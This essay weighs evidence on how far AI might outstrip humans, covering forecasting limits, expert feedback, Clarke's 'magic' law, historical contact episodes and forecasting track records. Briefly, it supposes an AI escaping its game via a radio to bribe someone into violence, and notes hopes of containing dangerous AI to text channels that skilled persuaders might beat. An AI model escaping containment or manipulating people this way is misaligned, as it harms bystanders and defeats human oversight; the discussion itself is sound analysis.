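Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that chess is a misleading example. In their view, people are powerful because of their technology, which AI adds to, and human biology sets no important limit. They expected AI to leave people far behind on few real-world tasks, because in many fields experts are already close to the best possible performance and the remaining errors come from chance. In particular, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

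*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. The persuasion study is evidence against the general idea that experts are near the limit, since the AI moved opinions much further than champion debaters did. But changing someone's mind about a policy is different from getting them to act against their interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild example of acting against one's interests. The study also compared the AI with individuals who could not paste in prepared text, while Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams with tools. Such a team could presumably match the AI by having an AI write its messages, though it is unclear what the people would then contribute.

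For some years, teams of people and chess engines outplayed engines alone. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and engines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Engines then improved until a person's advice was about as likely to harm as to help. The reply uses this history to warn that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may not hold up over time, and the warning is fair for any task in which the machine keeps improving.

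Forecasting has a limit that anyone can calculate. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event really has a probability *p*, the best possible average score is

*p* × (1 − *p*)

For events with a true probability of 80%, the best Brier score any forecaster can expect on average is 0.16 (lower is better), unless it finds information that changes the probability. Nobody knows how much of what now looks like chance in politics would become predictable with better information.

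Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong only if models forecast much better than the best human teams, and tournament results have not yet shown this. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model in its continuing test scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower is better). A straight-line projection put parity around November 2026. In the summer of 2025 an AI from the British company Mantic came eighth in a public contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the human entrants. Models have improved a great deal since then and may already have caught up with superforecasters.

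### What leaves room at the top

Sotala's review of research on human expertise, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, helps explain why the gap varies so much between tasks. People become experts by practising with quick, clear feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters get this feedback and perform well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers mostly don't, and Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists them among the professions that perform poorly.

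Feedback helps only when there is something to learn from it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it is trustworthy only where there are reliable signs of what will happen. They thought there were such signs in medicine but practically none for predicting the prices of individual stocks.

The last factor is how far ahead one has to look. According to Klein, people imagining how a situation will develop can handle about three causes and six steps. Computer models can handle thousands of variables, so a machine's advantage should be largest where many causes interact predictably. Chess and Go are examples, while noughts and crosses requires too little planning ahead for a machine to have any advantage.

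Poor human performance therefore doesn't show by itself how much better AI could do. Parole officers may predict badly because reoffending is mostly chance, in which case AI will be little better, or because they rarely learn what happened to the people they released, in which case an AI with the complete records could be much better. Sotala also notes that the limit on how well outcomes can be predicted may change. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had a theory of which signs to look for.

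### From closed tasks to open ones

Programs became so strong at chess and Go partly because a computer can simulate both games perfectly and determine immediately who has won. Mathematics shares part of this advantage because the proof checker Lean can check whether a proof is valid, though not whether the theorem was worth proving. An AI that practices conversation with a simulated person learns only what its own model of people already contains. Sotala thinks the enormous amount of conversation recorded online could make up for much of this limitation, because an AI can predict what someone said next and check the prediction against the record.

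Running a company, governing a country or developing a drug gives much slower feedback. The results take years and depend on many things besides the decision. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* describe a "big gap between models and products" and argue that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. This point is more about how people adopt AI than how able it could become, but it is a good reason not to assume from a test score that AI is ahead of people in the outside world.

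The gaps measured so far are likely to be smaller on tasks with slow feedback. Even in persuasion, a lead of 5.6 points at the end of a conversation had shrunk to 1.5 points some months later, and an election depends on the later figure. But there is little reason to expect the gap to vanish, because people also learn slowly from slow feedback. A manager might see the results of twenty major decisions in a career, while an AI with copies in a thousand companies could see as many in a week if the companies let it compare their results.

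## Technology that looks like magic

Ratings measure how far chess engines are ahead of people, but nobody can rate a superintelligence. People who want to convey how far ahead it might be often say its work would look like magic to us. The comparison comes from the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who made it the last of his three laws about predicting technology.

### Clarke's three laws

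Clarke published his first law in a 1962 essay: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says that it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. In the same essay he wrote that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them into the impossible, which others later called his second law. His third law, "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", appeared in a January 1968 letter to the journal Science about UFOs, and he added it to the essay when he revised it in 1973.

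Clarke's essay "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination" is one of two in his book *Profiles of the Future* about experts who ruled out things that later happened. He thought the experts went wrong in two ways.

Arthur C. Clarke called it a failure of nerve when experts had the facts they needed but would not follow them to the right conclusion. Early in the twentieth century, the astronomer Simon Newcomb thought it proven that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine. In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton argued that no explosive could send anything to the Moon. A gram of matter moving fast enough to escape the Earth carries about 15,000 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so he concluded that the explosive could not even lift itself. His figures were right, but a rocket burns its fuel on the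 way up and leaves the exhaust behind, so most of the fuel never has to escape.

Other experts reasoned well but lacked a fact that nobody had yet discovered, which Clarke called a failure of imagination. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within thirty years, astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colours.

He also imagined showing modern machines to Benjamin Franklin, Galileo, Leonardo da Vinci and Archimedes. He thought all four could work out how a diesel engine or a helicopter worked, though the workmanship would amaze them. They would not understand a television or a nuclear reactor, because they would know nothing of the electrons and atomic nuclei involved. Yet inventors built the first diesel engines and the first televisions only about thirty years apart, more than two thousand years after Archimedes.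 How magical a technology looks therefore seems to depend more on whether the viewer knows the principles behind it than on how many years ahead it is.

Clarke chose his experts because they were wrong, so they don't show how often such experts are right. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and 250 years later its judgement still stands. Clarke also listed inventions that people had long expected, such as submarines and flying machines, and ones that nobody had expected, such as X-rays and nuclear energy. But his list of expected inventions includes levitation, invisibility and immortality, which nobody has achieved. History gives us good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't help much in predicting which apparently impossible things will happen.

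### The air conditioner

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, but knows that it will not tip the board over. Even a program for noughts and crosses could surprise its opponent if it could act outside the game. Yudkowsky imagines one that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the player in the face.

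In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts that we don't know, so we would not recognise its winning plan as a good one even if we saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without explaining it or turning one on, they would see no reason to think it would work.

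An air conditioner compresses a vapour until it is hot, lets it give off heat outdoors and turn to liquid, and then lets the liquid evaporate indoors, which draws heat out of the room. People in hot countries had long cooled water in porous jars, which also work by evaporation, so a patient teacher could have started from something familiar. Anyone standing in front of a working air conditioner would also feel the cold air. Someone in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of the machine could not have invented it or judged the sketch, but could probably have learned how the machine works. A chimpanzee could do none of these things. The air conditioner is therefore a good precedent only for plans that we could learn to understand, even if we could not assess them in advance.

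A plan that nobody recognises as good may simply be bad. Yudkowsky notes that an AI less competent than people could still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to handle. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game, its 37th move looked like a mistake to professional commentators but turned out to be excellent. In the fourth, after a brilliant move by Lee, it played several moves that also looked like mistakes. These were real mistakes, and it lost the game.

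### Surprising the Victorians

Yudkowsky made a broader version of the argument in 2008, in "Recursion, Magic", a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky. Magic is the last of five reasons he gives for expecting sudden leaps from an AI that improves itself. The others are advances that set off further advances, gains that are reinvested, insights that make hard problems easy, and recursion, in which a system improves the thing that does the improving.

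He uses "magic" to mean achievements that earlier people would not have thought to predict. If asked about the future, Victorians would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines. A few visionaries might have suggested space travel or computers, but hardly anyone would have described nanotechnology. Anyone who tried in 1900 to set limits on what people could do in the next billion years would have ruled out things that happened before the century was over, such as turning lead into gold.

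Humans produced all of those surprises. Yudkowsky argues that a smarter mind could surprise us more deeply, as a gun surprises a wolf. He concludes that people should expect a significant chance of being as surprised as the Victorians would have been by nanotechnology, not just surprised that it arrived 50% faster than they thought.

The history supports that fairly modest conclusion. But his own example shows that an "impossible" feat may bring very little power. Near-collisions between lead nuclei at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold between 2015 and 2018, far too little to bring the wealth alchemists wanted. Some limits that a careful physicist would have set in 1900 also still hold, including the impossibility of perpetual motion.

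### Three meanings of magic

People use the word for at least three different things, and only two of them can be evidence of a capability gap.

People who call a technology magic often mean that they don't know how someone got a result. The air conditioner is magic in this sense, because the viewer lacks knowledge that its makers have. Secrecy can have the same effect. From 1770, a supposed chess-playing machine known as the Turk amazed audiences in Europe and later America, but a human player was hidden in the cabinet. Sometimes nobody knows how a product works, including the people who make it. Chemists sold aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain.

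People also call a feat magic when they know roughly what it involves but did not think anyone could do it, such as playing ten games of chess at once without seeing a board. Their reaction can be evidence of a gap in skill, and it is better evidence if they know what ordinary people can do with enough practice.

The remaining meaning of "magic" is a breach of physical law. If an AI seemed to send a message faster than light, either the observation would be wrong or physicists would have misunderstood the law. In the second case, the AI would have broken only our description of nature, and its feat would be another result whose mechanism we don't know. A forecaster who expects AI to overturn a well-tested law needs evidence from physics, because the AI's intelligence alone doesn't show that the law is wrong.

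### A low threshold

A feat can seem magical without coming anywhere near the limits of physics. Expertium, in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 essay, gives five examples, all of them human:

- Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, has picked out Indonesia from a patch of blue sky and Jordan from its pavement.
- Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison.
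- The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of floors and windows.
- Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at chess while blindfolded.
- Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a telephone.

Expertium argues that anyone who finds these people surprising should expect a superintelligence to surprise them more. Guzmán and Voss seem especially relevant because some people hope to control a dangerous AI by letting it communicate only through text.

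Readers who commented on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* disputed most of its examples. They said that Rainbolt's video is a selection of his best guesses and that dozens of players are better than he is. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while he was in prison, and associates brought him suitcases of cash for bribes. Robbers surrounded by police usually do best to give up, so Voss may have talked them into acting in their own interest. Strong chess players already picture positions in their heads, so blindfold play is less remarkable than it looks.

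These corrections support the essay's title better than its conclusion. If a selective video and some bribed guards are enough to impress people, a feat does not have to be very advanced to look like magic.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a huge gap between AI and humans is as likely as a modest one, and then becomes convinced that AI's work will look like magic. If a huge gap would certainly look like magic and a modest one would do so 80% of the time, the probability of a huge gap rises only from 50% to 56%. If a modest gap would look like magic just 10% of the time, the probability rises to 91%. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because people are easily impressed.

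One commenter made a better argument for a large gap: each of these people has one extraordinary skill, while an AI could have all of them and use them many times over. Another replied that most of the skills would be of little use, since a camera can record a skyline and a chess engine can beat Carlsen. A third said that AI systems built for Rainbolt's game had been far better than him for years. If so, AI has surpassed one of the people whose skills the essay presents as seemingly magical, without gaining any obvious power over anyone.

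Smartphones and atomic bombs obey the laws of physics, yet nobody in 1800 could have built or foreseen either. People who expect a small gap between AI and humans say that intelligence is not magic, which is true but does little to support their view. Known physical limits still leave room for computing to improve by many orders of magnitude. Someone who expects a small gap has to say what would hold AI back, as Kelly did when he pointed to the time that experiments take.

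### Unpredictable moves and predictable winners

Critics also complain that the comparison with magic lets a forecaster credit AI with any power without describing a mechanism. Asked how an AI would cure ageing in a month, the forecaster can say that it would use a method we can't imagine, just as people in the eleventh century couldn't imagine air conditioning. The forecaster could give the same answer about mind reading or teleportation, so it gives no reason to expect one of these more than another. The forecaster can also dismiss any objection by treating each gap in the explanation as a sign of how far ahead the AI is.

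Chess is the usual analogy for arguing that it is unreasonable to demand an AI's exact plan before believing that it would succeed. Yudkowsky points out that if you could predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So a weaker player cannot expect to foresee a stronger player's moves, but can still foresee the result. In another essay, from 2008, Yudkowsky observed that he could not predict Kasparov's moves against an ordinary player but could confidently predict that Kasparov would win.

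The reply is right about plans, but confidence in the result needs a basis. In chess, it comes from thousands of earlier games and from rules that give both players equal pieces. Someone who knew only that one player was far stronger could not safely bet on that player to win after starting without a queen. There is no comparable record for curing ageing in a month, and nobody knows whether it can be done.

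A forecaster therefore doesn't have to specify how the AI would reach a goal, but still needs evidence that the AI would be better at the task than humans and that the goal is achievable. For example, physicists had evidence that an atomic bomb was achievable before anyone had a working design.

### Did the Aztecs take Cortés for a god?

The historian Camilla Townsend (2003) argues in *Burying the White Gods* that there is little sign the Aztecs ever seriously believed Hernán Cortés was a god. Comparisons with magic usually assume that a large technological lead awes the people on the other side, and the story about Cortés is the most famous evidence for this.

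In the familiar version, a god named Quetzalcoatl had disappeared in the east and promised to return on a certain date, and Cortés happened to land that year. Cortés's letters are the only surviving documents that an eyewitness certainly wrote at the time, and he never claimed in them that anyone thought he was a god. One of the first people to make that claim in print, in 1552, was his former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas.

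The Quetzalcoatl story took its full form only in the 1560s, in the Florentine Codex, a record of Aztec life that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Aztec students. Some scholars still think the myth is older than the conquest. But in the codex, the Aztecs also take an earlier captain, Juan de Grijalva, for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the argument from the coincidence of dates. Quetzalcoatl was not especially prominent in the Aztec capital. He was prominent in only one city in the empire, Cholula, which was also the only one to organise an attack on Cortés as he marched inland.

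Townsend suggests that Sahagún's Indigenous students repeated such a story because a prophecy made the defeat easier to explain. They were the sons and grandsons of the capital's nobles and priests, whom others might have blamed for failing to see the invasion coming. The Spanish conquerors and their heirs preferred to remember adoration rather than pain and rage.

The Aztecs seem to have called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". The word could also mean a powerful, capricious being or a person who played a god in a ceremony. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, recalled that Cortés once sent out Heredia, an old musketeer who was scarred, lame and blind in one eye, to play a *teotl*. Choosing him makes little sense if people expected a *teotl* to look glorious. The Aztecs also had no word for Spaniards and had to call them something. According to one friar,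 the first villagers to see a man on horseback thought he and the horse were a single creature. They realised their mistake within days and began calling the horses deer.

Townsend thinks the technological gap was large enough to make a Spanish victory inevitable sooner or later, a stronger claim than the record of failed expeditions elsewhere supports. But she argues that the Aztecs noticed the gap at once and responded intelligently. If she is right, a lead of more than two thousand years in ironworking briefly confused the Aztecs but led to very little worship of the Spanish.

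### Captain Cook and Lono

Europeans left many eyewitness accounts of Captain James Cook's visit to Hawaii, but scholars still disagree about what the Hawaiians thought of him. Cook reached the islands in November 1778 and landed at Kealakekua Bay in January 1779, during the Makahiki, a festival that marks the return of the god Lono. He left as the festival ended. A few days later, storm damage to a mast forced him back, and on 14 February the islanders killed him.

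The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians had received Cook as a form of the god Lono. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Sahlins held that Cook's forced return put him out of step with the ritual calendar. The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that the Hawaiians saw Cook as a chief who bore the name Lono. He thought that Europeans had made Cook into a god, following their own myths about explorers and "natives", and that Hawaiians reasoned as practically as anyone else. Sahlins answered him point by point in a 1995 book.

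In *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, Borofsky (1997) finds that the two scholars were partly talking past each other. Obeyesekere mainly wanted to raise doubts about sources that missionaries and naval officers had shaped, and he often offered his alternatives as guesses. Sahlins compared as many sources as he could to find a consistent pattern, and listed 316 works to Obeyesekere's 152. Reviewers mostly liked Obeyesekere's book, though Borofsky notes that most of them did not know the Hawaiian evidence well. In *Aloha, aloha*, the philosopher Ian Hacking explains that he began on Obeyesekere's side, but the arguments persuaded him that Sahlins was probably right about Cook.

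Even Sahlins's version gives little support to the idea that advanced technology inspires worship, because in his account the welcome depended heavily on when Cook arrived. A visitor with worse ships might have had a similar reception during the festival. The Hawaiians also took a practical interest in what the ships carried. They traded eagerly for iron, and the fight in which Cook died began after some Hawaiians took one of his boats.

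### Cargo cults

The term "cargo cult" first appeared in print in 1945, in a magazine read by colonial settlers in the Pacific. It came to cover various movements in Melanesia, the islands north and north-east of Australia, whose members expected ships or planes to bring them manufactured goods, often sent by their ancestors. Anthropologists have mostly rejected the idea that these people were simply bewildered, as in the popular story of islanders who see aircraft they cannot understand, build imitation airstrips and wait. Some people did clear airstrips, including the followers of one leader on the island of Tanna in 1943.

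Peter Lawrence studied these movements on the coast of New Guinea for *Road Belong Cargo* (1964). The people he described believed that all valuable knowledge, including how to grow food, came from gods who had taught their ancestors the proper rituals. They never saw Europeans make the goods that arrived by ship, so it was reasonable to suppose that Europeans had a secret ritual for obtaining them. Peter Worsley emphasised politics in *The Trumpet Shall Sound* (1957), treating the movements as a response to colonial rule and inequality. Lamont Lindstrom argued in *Cargo Cult* (1993) that stories about cargo cults reveal at least as much about the Westerners who enjoy telling them as about the movements.

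The technological gap was real, and the islanders did not know how the technology worked. But if Lawrence is right, they went wrong because they saw the finished goods and none of the factories. People are in a similar position when they see an AI's best results but not its failed attempts or how much computing power it used.

### Who finds AI magical?

These histories depend on what people wrote down long afterwards, but researchers can ask people about AI directly. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compared 27 countries and then ran six studies with 4,746 people in total to test whether people who understand AI better are keener to use it. In one online survey, 64% of 301 respondents expected this, and all 36 executives surveyed at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about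 AI.

The studies found mostly the opposite. Participants took a 25- or 17-question multiple-choice test about AI, and the researchers compared their scores with their interest in using AI.

| Participants | Questions | What the researchers measured | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | 25 | Willingness to use AI for coursework (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | 17 | Use of AI in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
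| 1,006 US adults | 25 | Preference for AI over a person, five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | 17 | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | 25 | Preference for AI over a person, 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 members of a consumer panel | 17 | Preference for AI, tasks that seem to need human traits (1–7) | −0.12 |
| Same panel, other half | 17 | Preference for AI, other tasks (1–7) | +0.08 |

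Readiness to adopt AI was about six percentage points lower in countries with twice the AI talent score, or a little under four points lower after adjusting for differences in development.

Tully and colleagues think a sense of magic explains this. Someone who doesn't know how AI works may assume that a program needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, and so marvel that a machine can do it. People who know about training data and pattern matching are less impressed. This would also explain why the relationship reversed for tasks like checking facts, which don't seem to need human traits.

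Two of the studies asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "AI seems like wizardry". In the study with 1,000 participants, people with five fewer correct answers on average rated AI about 0.65 points more magical on the seven-point scale and reported 0.7 points more awe, but they also rated AI about 0.35 points less capable and were more afraid of it.

The relationships are fairly weak. The test scores account for about 11% of the differences in how magical people found AI in the sample of US adults, and for less than 5% in the sample of 1,000. In the US sample, the sense of magic seems to explain only a tenth to a third of the link between knowing less and preferring AI. The researchers measured what people knew but did not teach them anything, so the studies can't show that learning about AI makes it seem less magical.

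### Forecasts built on awe

The most useful result for forecasting is that people who found AI magical did not tend to think it more capable. People's awe at an AI depends partly on how little they know about it, so a forecaster who treats an audience's amazement as evidence of a large gap between AI and humans is partly measuring the audience's ignorance. A good lecture would make them less amazed by the same system without changing its abilities.

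A lack of awe also isn't evidence that the gap is small. The Aztecs faced a large technological lead but, on Townsend's account, felt little lasting awe, and people who use an impressive tool every day soon get used to it.

Researchers could get better evidence by showing specialists an AI's plan before anyone tries it, asking them whether it will work, and seeing whether they can understand its success afterwards. If the specialists kept rejecting plans that then succeeded, and could not see why even after months of explanation, the gap would be much larger than the one in the air conditioner example. AlphaGo's 37th move does not meet that standard, because professionals doubted it at first but soon understood why it was good and began to try similar moves.

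## How well forecasts by analogy have done

Researchers can check human forecasters by recording their predictions and waiting to see what happens, but few have done this for forecasts by analogy. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong searched for such work in 2004 and found very little. In a marketing study, a method based on past cases predicted sales no better than an expert buyer did. In another study, people who had recalled similar tasks were less over-optimistic about when they would finish an assignment.

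In an experiment by Green and Armstrong (2007), reported in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, experts who systematically used analogies predicted the outcomes of conflicts better than experts who relied on their judgement alone.

### Eight conflicts

The conflicts were real, and Green and Armstrong disguised the ones experts might have recognised. In one, nurses threatened to strike for more pay, and in another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Each expert read a description of at most two pages, with a list of three to six possible outcomes.

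Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could, noted how each one was like and unlike the case in question, and rated its similarity from 0 to 10. They also matched how each conflict had ended to one of the listed outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast, whatever the expert expected. They thought experts had useful knowledge but were unreliable at combining complex information.

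A 2004 working version by Green and Armstrong gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict.

| Conflict | Chance | Experts' own judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' protest | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players' pay | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Supermarket sales deal | 33 | 38 | 50 |
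| Water dispute | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one did best, getting 60% of their forecasts right. Working with other people did not help, and expertise alone helped very little. In a companion study, undergraduates got 29% right, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

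Without the water dispute, the averages are 29% and 39% instead of 32% and 46%. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. The questionnaire about analogies took more work, so the people who returned it may have been more careful or better informed. There is some evidence against this. Of the unaided forecasts, 44 came from people who had received that questionnaire but could not think of an analogy, and these were only somewhat more accurate than the rest. The doubt is more serious for the 60% figure, because someone who has lived through a similar dispute probably knows more about disputes in general.

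### Choosing an outcome and estimating a size

Forecasting how far AI could outpace humans is much harder than forecasting these conflicts. Guessing at random was right 28% of the time because one of the listed outcomes always counted as correct. Nobody can write such a list for superintelligence and be at all confident that it includes the right answer. The conflicts also involved people and organisations behaving in familiar ways, and forecasters could compare them with plenty of earlier strikes and takeovers. The most accurate experts had direct experience of a similar case, but nobody has direct experience of apes evolving into humans.

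Analogies can help people estimate a quantity when there are many close cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a course for Israeli high schools. The team expected to need 18 to 30 months to prepare its proposal. Kahneman then asked a member who had seen many such projects how the others had gone. He said that about 40% of the teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

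The colleague apparently had not used what he knew until someone asked him for it, which is a good argument for a formal procedure. But he could give a useful number only because he remembered many similar projects. Someone forecasting superintelligence has at most a handful of past cases, so the analogy is weak when judged by how many independent cases support it.

Green and Armstrong suspect that people usually stop looking once they find one analogy that supports their forecast. Their example is an oil refinery that the US Environmental Protection Agency approved at Eastport, Maine. Officials decided that Milford Haven, a port in Wales, was the most similar site and looked no further. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.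 People who cite only the medieval analogy make the same mistake as the officials.

### Science fiction writers and futurists

Nobody seems to have scored a large set of long-range technology forecasts made by analogy. The closest evidence is the record of long-range forecasts in general, made by many methods.

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. He wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction and ignored their fiction. The figures below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

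| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | Share right, counting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark for a good score. He calls the record "fine" because many of the correct predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would read documents on the screens of their phones, though he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did much worse, getting only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky thinks forecasters who weigh evidence and state probabilities should do better than writers who were mostly guessing.

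Some of the scores are debatable. A commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for predicting in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict within three months. According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, Luu thinks futurists have a bad record overall and that this counts against today's very long-range forecasts. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting accelerating progress, got 7% right. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, got 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. Several others' predictions were too vague to score.

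The verdicts differ partly because Karnofsky and Luu mostly judged different people. Luu also thinks near misses should count as misses and that Arb gave credit for statements too vague to be predictions. But he accepts that the three science fiction writers did considerably better than the futurists he judged.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about how to score Kurzweil's predictions. Volunteers had rated his predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky added up all the ratings, found that the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one, and placed Kurzweil's overall record between mediocre and fine. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 came out as true. Luu's method seems better here because the volunteers did not all rate the same predictions, so a simple total gives some predictions more weight than others.

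Karnofsky also asked whether thoughtful people can sometimes foresee surprising developments decades ahead, whereas Luu wanted to know which forecasting methods to trust. A success rate between a third and a half is enough to answer Karnofsky's question with a yes. Luu found that the weakest forecasters tended to extend exponential trends in fields they understood only superficially. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote about his own industry, got about half of his predictions right. But Luu chose Yegge from memory, and Yegge was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead.

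Luu's strict grading also has a drawback. He criticises futurists for being too certain, but he refused to grade any statement that something "may" happen, which excluded many of the predictions in which they had admitted doubt.

Kurzweil's record may be the most useful result for forecasting the capability gap. The volunteers judged his ten-year predictions to be right about as often as wrong, and his twenty-year predictions did much worse. He had mostly foreseen the direction of change and overestimated its speed. A forecaster who converts years of AI research into an estimate of a technological lead could make the same error.

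### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly forecasts of technology costs get worse. They took the cost records of 53 technologies, picked various past dates, and extended the trend of the few years before each date. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead to compare with actual costs.

In their simplest model, the average squared error is proportional to

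*t* + *t*² / *m*

Here *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from unpredictable events whose effects on the cost persist. The second comes from small errors in the estimated trend, which matter more the further ahead the forecast goes.

With five past changes, the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast 20 years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the expression, so it grows about ninefold. This error is in the logarithm of the cost, so it corresponds to a factor by which the forecast cost is off. If forecasts one year ahead are typically off by 10%, forecasts 20 years ahead are typically off by a factor of about 2.4. A longer record reduces the error. With 16 past changes, the 20-year value of the expression falls from 100 to 45.

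The actual errors grew with time much as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size throughout. A surprise in one year tended to carry over into the next, so Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model.

They needed many technologies because most of the records covered only 15 or 20 years, and one record of that length is far too short to show whether a range meant to contain 95% of outcomes really does. They assumed that every technology's cost follows the same kind of random process, but with its own average rate of improvement and volatility. They divided each forecast error by the technology's volatility so that they could combine errors for technologies such as transistors, polyester and Japanese beer, then compared the overall spread with the one the model predicted. The spread fitted the adjusted model's prediction well.

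Their test was a little easier than real forecasting because they left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

Even so, the ranges are wide. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules, which had been falling by about 10% a year. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.10. Extending the formula to a century, far beyond the horizons they mainly tested, gives a range from about 3,000 times below the central forecast to 3,000 times above it. So even a forecaster who knew that AI would put some technology exactly a century ahead would find it very hard to say how good or cheap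 that technology would be.

Experience curves, which predict cost from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date, may not add much independent support to forecasts from simple trends. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that experience curves forecast only slightly better than simple trends, and that when one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

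There are far fewer than 53 comparable records of the gap between AI and humans. Chess and Go have long histories of machines pulling ahead, but most other fields have only a few measurements. The method also assumes that whatever drove progress in the past will continue to do so. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption for a world where machines do the research.

### Forecasts of AI itself

People who forecast AI have recently tended to underestimate its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but the evidence is about how soon AI will reach the top of a benchmark, not how far beyond that level it will go.

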